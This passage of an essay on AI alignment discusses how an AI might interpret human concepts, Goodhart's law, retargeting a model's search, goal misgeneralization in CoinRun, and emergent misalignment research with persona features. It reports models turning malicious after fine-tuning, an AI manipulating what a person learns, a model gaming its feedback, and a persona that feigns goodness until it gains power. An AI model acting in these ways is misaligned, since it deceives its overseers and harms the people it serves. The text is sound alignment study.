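Wentworth's 2025 account of human values gives another reason not to treat a person's present concept as final. He thinks the brain treats pleasure and pain as evidence about what is valuable, and looks for the pattern that would explain them. This would help explain why most people avoid heroin even though it would give them intense pleasure. If he is right, people can be mistaken about their own values and learn more about them. He presents this as an empirical claim that experiments could in principle refute.

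Armstrong doesn't believe that human value has a true essence for revision to discover. He concludes that theory alone can't show that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. In his AXRP interview, he lists several ways to choose among candidates. An AI could use human feedback, or the feedback people would give under conditions they consider ideal. It could extend people's particular preferences first and then fit the results to people's views about what they ought to want, or it could start from those views. Armstrong says nobody knows which method is best and that some may fail immediately.

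The order in which people learn things may also affect the result. The landowner may decide that she has one tree if she first hears that the grove is one organism, but forty if she first watches a felled trunk die. An AI that controls what she learns could lead her to whichever answer suits its goals. Demski mentions a proposal, which he thinks came from Armstrong, to remove the manipulative routes of influence from the AI's model before it plans, but he doesn't know how to distinguish those from ordinary ways of informing someone. A cautious AI could at least make only the revisions to her concept that she would reach whatever order she learned the facts in.

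### Six cases

The table applies the four answers to six requests. In the last one, the landowner owns the wood jointly with her brother, who counts hazel as a tree.

| Request | Follow the world | Follow the person | Follow a trusted model | Follow the revised concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the trees | Finds the elms, but can't settle the hazel or the aspens | Settles the hazel, but can't tell elms from beeches | Shows which trees are alive, but not what counts as a tree | Can settle the aspens once she knows about the roots |
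| Make the village happy | Finds several patterns, and may pick the wrong one | Rejects fixed smiles, but has no view on unfamiliar plans | Works for ordinary plans, but not for those that alter people | May split into several concepts |
| Cure depression | Treats the linked symptoms | Looks for a single cause that may not exist | Works if the trust is justified | Probably keeps the wish to relieve the symptoms |
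| Please the ghosts | Finds nothing, or an absurd substitute | Finds nothing to act on | Finds nothing, or relies on a false model | Offers several revisions, none of which she trusts yet |
| Serve kosher food | Right if it studies observant communities, wrong if it studies only animals | Right except for her own mistakes | Right if she accepts its authority | May discard rules she still keeps |
| Protect the trees of two owners | Overrules one owner | Gives contradictory instructions | Settles the facts, but not the dispute | May or may not bring them together |

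None of the four answers works in every case. Following a trusted model seems best for depression, which is the problem Demski designed it for. Following the world also works fairly well there. Wentworth argued in 2025 that larger patterns still exist when we have a detailed model, just as a gas still has a temperature when we can describe its molecules. An AI that knows every link between poor sleep, tiredness and low mood could still recognise that they form a cluster, and try to break it up.

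If an AI takes its concept of happiness from patterns in the world, it may choose the most clear-cut pattern rather than the one that matters. Mood, life satisfaction and activity in the brain's pleasure circuits could all be real patterns in the village. If pleasure-circuit activity were the easiest to define, an AI that chose it could drug all the villagers into bliss. Their smiles would be real, but the mayor would be horrified. The best fix is for the AI to treat the patterns as candidates and let the mayor reject some of them.

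Armstrong's company has published a test of whether an AI can produce such candidates. In a simple version, the AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It later finds that the expression and the word don't always match, and has to propose several goals that fit what it has learned. Armstrong strongly believes that an AI trained on videos of happy people could find the idea of real people being happy without much difficulty. Filling the world with such videos would fit the training data best, but real happiness would fit much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He hasn't proved this, and the mayor would still have to say what sort of happiness she meant.

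A treatment might make the villagers cheerful and satisfied but unable to grieve at funerals. She may not be able to say whether they are happy, because her present concept of happiness may not cover this case. A model she trusts to measure the happiness of ordinary villagers may mislead her about treated ones, because all her reasons for trusting it came from ordinary villagers. The AI should rely on her trust in the model only under the conditions in which she acquired it, and ask her again before going beyond them.

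Asking for the *closest* natural abstraction to a concept fails for ghosts, because some pattern is always closest, even if it isn't close. Creaking floorboards may cause most reported hauntings, but an AI that oiled the floorboards to please the ghosts would have misunderstood what people mean by "ghost". Designers could fix this by limiting how distant a match may be and letting the AI report that it found nothing within the limit.

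Relying on a model the believer trusts creates the opposite problem with ghosts. She may say that an AI without a variable for ghosts can't track their happiness, and by her own standards she is right. She may prefer a medium's model that reports on the ghosts every evening, and Demski's condition allows this. He accepts that people's standards for a more accurate model are subjective, because the hidden variables may not exist. One fix is to require that a model also predict things she can check. For example, if the medium's ghosts say where a lost ring is, she can look there. This would expose some false models, but not one that made claims only about ghosts.

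Kosher food is harder for the revised concept than for the others. A customer who studied enough history might stop keeping the dietary laws, or might keep them more strictly. Even if the AI can predict that she would stop keeping them after ten years of study, it shouldn't serve her pork tonight. It should act on a revision only after she has made it herself, by methods she accepts.

The other three answers do better if the AI takes into account whom it is serving. An AI that follows the person can repeat her mistakes about the rules, which she would probably want her rabbi to correct. A trusted model could catch those mistakes, but knowing the rules wouldn't by itself give it the authority to apply them. Many people who keep kosher look for a certificate from a recognised human supervisor, and even a very accurate AI wouldn't automatically count as one.

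When the landowner and her brother disagree, following the world helps by giving them both the same answer. But that answer will match only one of their views, and hazel is so near the boundary that the choice may be arbitrary. The best solution is to stop using the word "tree". Both owners know that hazel is woody, has many stems and grows back after cutting, so neither is wrong about the plant. They disagree about whether to cut it, and they can negotiate over that without agreeing on what a tree is, for instance by cutting half of it each year.

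In his 2025 account, Wentworth set aside the question of how to combine several people's values because he thinks it gets far more attention than it deserves. This is reasonable for describing one person's values. But an AI that serves a village can't set the question aside for long, since Marti and colleagues found that even two people who use the same common noun often have different concepts of what it means.

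### When no good translation exists

The corridor example in de Blanc's paper suggests how an AI might notice that a translation is poor. His best maps can translate a cell of the five-cell corridor into the old four-cell model and back. This round trip returns to the same cell with probability 1 from either end, 0.715 from the cells next to the ends, and only 0.276 from the middle cell. The old model has no good counterpart for the middle cell, and an AI could detect this from the round trip without anyone specifying the right translation. It could then avoid acting on its values in states with such a low probability of return.

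A good score wouldn't prove that the translation was right, because a code that consistently swapped "happy" and "sad" would also survive the round trip. Armstrong's related test compares the predictions of the old and new models after translating them into the same terms. The old gas laws follow from a model of bouncing atoms if the atoms are all of one simple kind, so the new model only refines the old one. With several kinds of atom, the predictions may differ. If they do, the AI can conclude that the old concepts contained an error and that any goal defined in terms of them should be re-examined.

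In August 2026, Zarncke's *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, an attempt to map the whole field, turned a similar requirement into a general rule. When something relevant to people's values changes, either the AI's checked abstraction should change with it or the AI should become more uncertain. It should never fail silently. The map organises the problems but doesn't show how to build such an AI. Zarncke wrote its summary of the problems with help from a language model, and partly conceded a commenter's criticism that some of the accompanying formal proofs were trivial.

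Once an AI knows that a translation is bad, it needs something else to act on. Putnam noticed a small version of this problem. If someone points to a glass of gin by mistake and says "this is water", she doesn't want anyone to accept her definition, so "fallback" conditions apply. Wentworth describes two fallbacks for goals, using a farmer who wants a new hen to be third in the pecking order. If the hens have no pecking order, the farmer can try to create one, or he can ask why he wanted the hen to be third and pursue that purpose instead.

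Creating the missing pattern seems dangerous for a very powerful AI. If it found that happiness was several loosely related things, it could make its task well defined by altering people until those things became one. Returning to the purpose is usually safer. The mother who asked for a cure for depression wants her son to sleep, eat and enjoy his friends again, and the AI can help with that whether or not depression is a single thing.

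This works less well in Demski's community of ghost-pleasers, because their reasons for being honest and diligent also refer to ghosts. A commenter on his post suggested looking at behaviour as well as stated reasons. People who light incense for ghosts may also do it because their neighbours do, or because they like the smell, and some of those reasons could remain if they stopped believing in ghosts. But Demski's believer wants time to think first, and until then the AI should keep her options open and avoid acting on its own guess.

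The same caution takes little effort in the aspen grove. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the landowner meant the root system. If it lets the road crew fell thirty-nine trunks, the expected loss is 0.05 × 39, or about two trees, and it can avoid this by asking her a question that takes a minute to answer. Demski also allows that people might approve of an AI's policies without believing that it tracks any particular variable they care about. For example, the landowner could tell it to fell nothing without her permission.

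Asking a person what she meant would not help much in the extreme case described in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, where human concepts don't fit into the AI's model at all. The AI would misunderstand her answer for the same reason it misunderstood her request. People could then only decide how much to let the AI do, and the safe amount might be very little for anything that depended on their values.

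### Must one answer serve for every concept?

A natural compromise is to follow the world's actual structure for physical things and one of the other answers for concepts that depend on people. Putnam's examples partly support this. Speakers defer to experts about what counts as gold or an elm, but he says that "chair" involves no such division of labour. If someone asks for more chairs in the village hall, the AI has no expert to consult about whether a stool counts, so it should go by what the villagers would sit on.

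But the table doesn't fit the compromise very well. Hazel is a physical thing, but the landowner's own concept is the better guide to it. Kosher food depends on people, but someone who keeps kosher may defer to a rabbi much as she defers to a jeweller about gold. In both the elm and kosher cases, the person would accept correction. The landowner will say she was wrong if the AI tells her that the tree she has been calling an elm is a beech, but if it tells her that hazel is a tree, she'll still want it cut.

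The AI could therefore ask, for each part of a concept, what would make her accept correction. If facts about the world would, the AI should go by the facts. If she would accept correction only from someone with better judgement, it should use a model she has reason to trust. If she would want to think it over, it should wait for her revised concept, and if nothing would change her mind, it should use the concept she has. A single word may need more than one of these rules. For "tree", she accepts correction about which trunks are elms and which are alive, but not about the hazel.

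On this view, the AI should follow the person first, because her own concept determines when it should defer to something else. Demski's condition has this structure, since the AI may rely on its better model only if she believes in it. This view also explains why Putnam's argument is convincing about water and much less convincing about hazel. His speakers of 1750 already meant to talk about whatever was in the lakes, and would have accepted a chemist's correction.

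But people often don't know in advance what would change their minds, and the AI has to predict it. This is easy for elms and hard for the believer in ghosts. It may be hardest for the question of who counts. If the mayor wants everyone in her village to be happy, does that include a villager's digital copy, if one is ever possible? Engineers could tell her how accurate the copy was, but it isn't clear that any fact about the copy would count as a correction. Zarncke separates the question of whom or what a person's values apply to from the question of what those values are, and found little existing work on the first. He cautions that the gap may reflect differences in terminology or mistakes in his map.

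He also found little work on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The proposal resembles following the revised concept, but for all of a person's values at once. Zarncke first thought it might be an alternative route to alignment that avoided five of the other open problems. About two weeks later, after feedback from readers, he no longer saw it as a separate route.

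## From having a concept to valuing it

Suppose the mayor has decided exactly what she means by a happy village, and her AI has a variable that tracks it accurately. The AI may still do nothing to make the village happy, just as con artists often understand very well what their victims want without trying to help them get it.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports something like this in a language model, Llama-3.3-70B. *Fine-tuning* the model, or training it further, on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that counted as misaligned from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers took a direction in the original model's internal activity that made its answers more honest and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity. The honesty score rose above 74%, higher than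 the original model's, and misaligned answers fell to between 20% and 25%. The fine-tuned model seems to have kept its representation of honesty while acting on it less.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. But language models learn from human writing first, so they already have concepts like honesty and helpfulness when developers begin to shape their behaviour. According to the essay, this order of learning makes such concepts more likely to structure the models' motives.

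Giving an AI a goal should be easier if the goal is a natural abstraction, because the AI probably already has a compact variable for it, and a rough indication may be enough to pick that variable out. The landowner's private idea of a tree has to be specified more exactly, because many slightly different ideas would fit most of what she says. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if the environment determines abstractions, designers could build a fairly simple optimiser around an AI's representation of human values, although it calls this "far from a sufficient plan". A natural concept is easier to find and point to, but its being natural gives the AI no reason to care about it.

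Designers may also be able to specify an individual concept indirectly. The phrase "whatever the landowner means by 'tree'" picks out her concept even if the designers have never heard of her hazel. Demski describes an AI that has the abstract goal of cooperating with people but starts out knowing little about what they want. He would teach an AI this kind of goal first, because an AI that understands that it is trying to learn human values can help correct later mistakes. One critic was unsure that this would be easier than teaching a plain value, such as wanting people to have plenty of resources and be free to spend them wisely.

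### Feedback and what it is meant to teach

Developers usually train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better. Demski argues that developers can't use these scores to distinguish an AI that has adopted the intended concept from one that has modelled the process producing the scores.

Suppose the landowner labels 1,000 photographs to teach her AI what a living tree is, but mislabels 20 because of convincing plastic leaves. An AI that has learned "living tree" will agree with 980 of her labels, while one that has learned "whatever she will label a living tree" will agree with all 1,000, so training that rewards agreement will favour the second. If she had made no mistakes, both would have agreed with every label, and training would not have favoured either.

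Her labelling is also a real pattern in the world, and an AI that studies her could learn it easily. So even if living trees are a natural abstraction, the training signal may fit her labelling better.

A defender of shard theory doubted that this matters for agents that learn from rewards without coming to care about reward itself. Demski replied, in the critic's terms, that if an agent ever forms a habit of modelling the feedback, the feedback cannot discourage it, because the habit produces excellent scores. Other habits may or may not survive. The argument doesn't show that such a habit will form, only that output scores won't remove a competent one.

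To counter this, he suggests giving feedback on how the AI reaches its answers. A trainer could then favour the intended interpretation even if it predicts the labels slightly less well. In the landowner's case, the trainer would reward the AI for reasoning about roots and sap instead of about what she is likely to notice. Somebody would have to be able to see which kind of reasoning the AI was using.

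### Why a near miss matters

Demski doubts that a slightly wrong target is good enough, because of *Goodhart's law*. When someone optimises a measure hard, it stops tracking what it was meant to measure.

For example, the landowner might judge the health of her wood by how green it looks in satellite pictures. In her county, greener woods are healthier, and if her AI waters the saplings and treats diseases, both greenness and health will improve. But if it searches millions of plans for the one that gives the greenest picture, it may choose one that covers the trees in ivy and kills them.

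A commenter on Demski's post found it odd to talk about approximating human values, since people may have no precise values to approximate. If so, it is hard to say in general how far off an approximation is. But the landowner can object to the ivy without having precise values, because the result is bad under every version of what she might have wanted.

### How many concepts lie near the target?

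The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner worries that there are too many natural abstractions close to "human values". If there were only one, a rough indication of it would be safe, because an AI would have no other natural abstraction to confuse it with. But people describe one another in many different vocabularies, and several abstractions in these vocabularies are called "human values". If none of them is natural, designers can't assume that an AI will share any of them. If one is natural, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are. In that case, the structure of the world would rule out most other concepts, but designers would still have to single out the one they meant, using careful examples and high standards for telling good results from bad ones.

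*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply whose author says they are unconfident, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if more of the algorithms that learn efficiently about our universe favour it, and if it takes a simpler form in their world-models. On this view, AI systems should mostly use the most natural candidate. The reply defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that we would, if fully informed, be happy for a powerful system to optimise. It tentatively suggests that the most natural candidate is a minimal summary of these ideal values rather than the values themselves.

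A reader objected that this concedes Steiner's point, since the AI would learn something other than what we want it to optimise. The author replied that the summary captures what different models of human values have in common, and thought that optimising it would at least not destroy humanity, but gave no argument for the latter claim. If the summary includes avoiding pain but leaves out grief at funerals, an AI that optimised it hard might produce the cheerful villagers who cannot mourn.

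Wentworth offers a different answer. He claims that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with none arbitrarily close to another, so a pointer that comes close enough is unambiguous. Two people may define snow in slightly different words, and a skier may distinguish more kinds of it, but he expects each of their intuitive notions to be one of a limited number of options. This fits his argument that people can learn a word from a few examples, but only if they already use the abstraction. He also notes that a pointer can keep referring to the same thing after new discoveries. People still believed that the things in the forest were trees after they saw through a microscope that wood consists of cells.

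The number of examples needed to single out a concept depends on how often the candidates differ. Ten yes-or-no examples can single out one concept from about a thousand (2¹⁰) candidates if each example rules out half of those remaining. But if two concepts differ in only 1% of cases, there is an 82% chance that twenty randomly chosen examples will include none of those cases, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 examples. Steiner allows that abstractions might form a continuum, in which case some pairs would differ in even fewer cases.

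Discreteness therefore helps with near neighbours, but it doesn't help us choose between candidates that are far apart, as mood and life satisfaction may be. In *Take 5*, Steiner adds that a network may never learn the second candidate. Once the network has found one way to solve a task, a second way doesn't improve its score, so training doesn't reward finding one.

One reader thought a more modest target might avoid much of the trouble. An AI could carry out a single technical task without strong side effects and then shut down. This AI would need a good concept of a side effect, but not of human values as a whole.

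### Retargeting the search

Designers could also try to avoid teaching by examples altogether. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes that they open a trained model and set its goal directly. His plan, "retargeting the search", has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept that corresponds to the intended target, such as human values or what the user intends.
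2. Find the process inside the model that searches for ways to achieve a goal.
3. Rewire that process so that the concept becomes its goal.

The plan assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the model has to contain something that corresponds to the target in a form people can find. It also assumes that the model has a general search process that can take different goals. Wentworth expects that in practice the researchers would have to express the target by combining several of the model's own concepts, and would have to repeat the operation while the model was still learning. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values".

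If the plan worked, it would avoid Demski's difficulty with feedback, since researchers wouldn't rely on scores to instil the goal. They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

The longest dispute in the comments was about the search process. A critic pointed out that a model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans with only enough computing power for 10¹⁵ operations. It must rely mostly on heuristics that suggest a few good plans, and those heuristics may suit only the old goal. Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised heuristics for judging who is winning. If its goal were changed to collecting as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would be useless and its tables of solved endgames would need recalculating.

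Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between any two points is a useful hint about the route, even though it ignores the walls. People can also take on varied tasks, from finding housing for thirteen guests at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas, which suggests that human minds contain a search process that accepts new goals. The critic came to accept that a trained model might be built this way, but still expected most systems to be more specialised.

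The search's original target might also have no description in human terms. If the target is stored in one place, researchers could replace it without understanding it. But if it is spread across thousands of habits that generate plans, changing one setting would leave those habits producing plans for an aim nobody can describe, and researchers couldn't easily check whether the habits were gone.

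*The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that the new target may be too imprecise. It gives the example of an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he wants to know whether to eat meat. He probably cares about something closer to whether animals can suffer, but his concept is too vague for him to say so. A model likewise learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. After retargeting, it might behave well for a while, then learn more about the subject and find that the target can be extended in several ways. The post suggests including the target in the reward throughout training, so that the model keeps refining the concept as it grows more capable. That again requires people to specify the target well themselves.

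### The agent that ran past the coin

Experiments can show which goals training produces. The classic example uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

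They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same points in every training level, and running right seems to have been easier to learn.

The coin and the end of the level are easy to tell apart, so the problem was not that the two concepts were too similar. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers repeated the training with 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the end. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, but they thought the difference might be due only to their agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

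Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's choice of goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and showed that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in the level. In *CoinRun*, a different kind of agent kept learning in the new levels without reward, and turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

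Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted, so its goal was tied more to colour than to shape. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, but when they became plentiful, the agent tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

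### Insecure code and the villain

These agents were small networks that learned one game from scratch. A language model already has thousands of human concepts when developers fine-tune it, so what it learns from fine-tuning can become linked to any of them.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of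 the effect disappeared.

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it initially assigns a 1% probability to the author being malicious, and that a malicious author would leave a security hole in 95% of answers and an ordinary author in 5%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 19, so after three the odds are 19³/99, or about 69 to 1. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of author would supply it, so the code is not evidence of malice. Another explanation is that the changes that teach the model the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

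*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also caused broad misalignment. This suggests that the model needed very little information to find the bad behaviour and perhaps already had a representation of it.

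To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They narrowed the list to ten features that strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most effective one "toxic persona", where a *persona* is a character that a model can imitate. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona while working out their answers. But training on just 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

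The effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four open models through harmful training, while harmless training on the same subjects almost never caused misalignment. When they increased a single feature in one of the harmlessly trained models, the rate rose to 62%. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the features controlling misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

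Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues think that the form of the answers, or the machine-written phrasing, must matter. If the form explains the result, it fits the difference between having a concept and acting on it. Training on stories about villains teaches a model what villains are like, whereas training it to answer as a villain may make it behave like one.

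Nadaf looked for the structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in its activity. Much of this difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing the difference throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the activity left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the difference to the original model's activity produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

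But removing it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so he may have removed the ability to play any bad character. His own fine-tunes also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational ones 4.5% to 8.0%. This is one researcher's work on one model, but it is a reason to be cautious about the idea that the model infers an author's intentions.

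Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, add that a model's activity on a question before narrow fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards. This also suggests that the model's existing concepts guide how far a lesson spreads. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as still contested, and cites work in which measured rates of misalignment changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

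The experiments suggest that a model in training adopts whichever available concept fits the examples and requires the least change. In CoinRun that concept was narrower than the designers intended, and with insecure code it was much broader. Neither result shows that the chosen concept was a natural abstraction, since the concept of a villain, like that of the gentleman in English novels, may come only from human stories.

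### Could a good character guide a superintelligence?

If a few thousand examples can bring out a villainous character in a model, other examples might bring out a good one. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), language models learn to simulate many characters from text, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* regards personas as an especially tractable way to steer how models behave in new situations.

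*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post from March 2026, accepts this picture as roughly true of current models but doubts that it will hold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). No text describes how a real, kind superintelligence behaves, so a model would have to extrapolate. It would do so under heavy training on tasks like programming and mathematics, which is very different from how people would choose to grow wiser. The post concludes that the two processes would probably lead to different results.

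A simple natural abstraction of goodness could guide both shots, but the author doubts that one exists. People who claim to have found one mostly seem to have left out a large part of what the author values. The author also thinks the theorems about natural latents don't help, because a superintelligence would predict the world better than we do.

One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example of a kind superintelligence to imitate. Another expected the motives that developers strengthen during training to persist as a model becomes more capable. On this view, the danger is a persona that was only pretending to be good and stops once it has power. A third suggested aiming instead for trustworthy AI safety researchers of human ability, who already appear as characters in the training text and could work on superintelligence themselves.

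These replies weaken the claim that failure is nearly certain, but they don't supply the missing target. Another commenter thought that a model might correctly work out what a benevolent character is like and still not act as one. The character doesn't exist, and the closest thing to a definition is the developers' mental picture of it. A much more perceptive model would notice that it is a set of numbers in a computer and not that character. It would also face choices that the picture doesn't cover, because the developers never had to imagine them.
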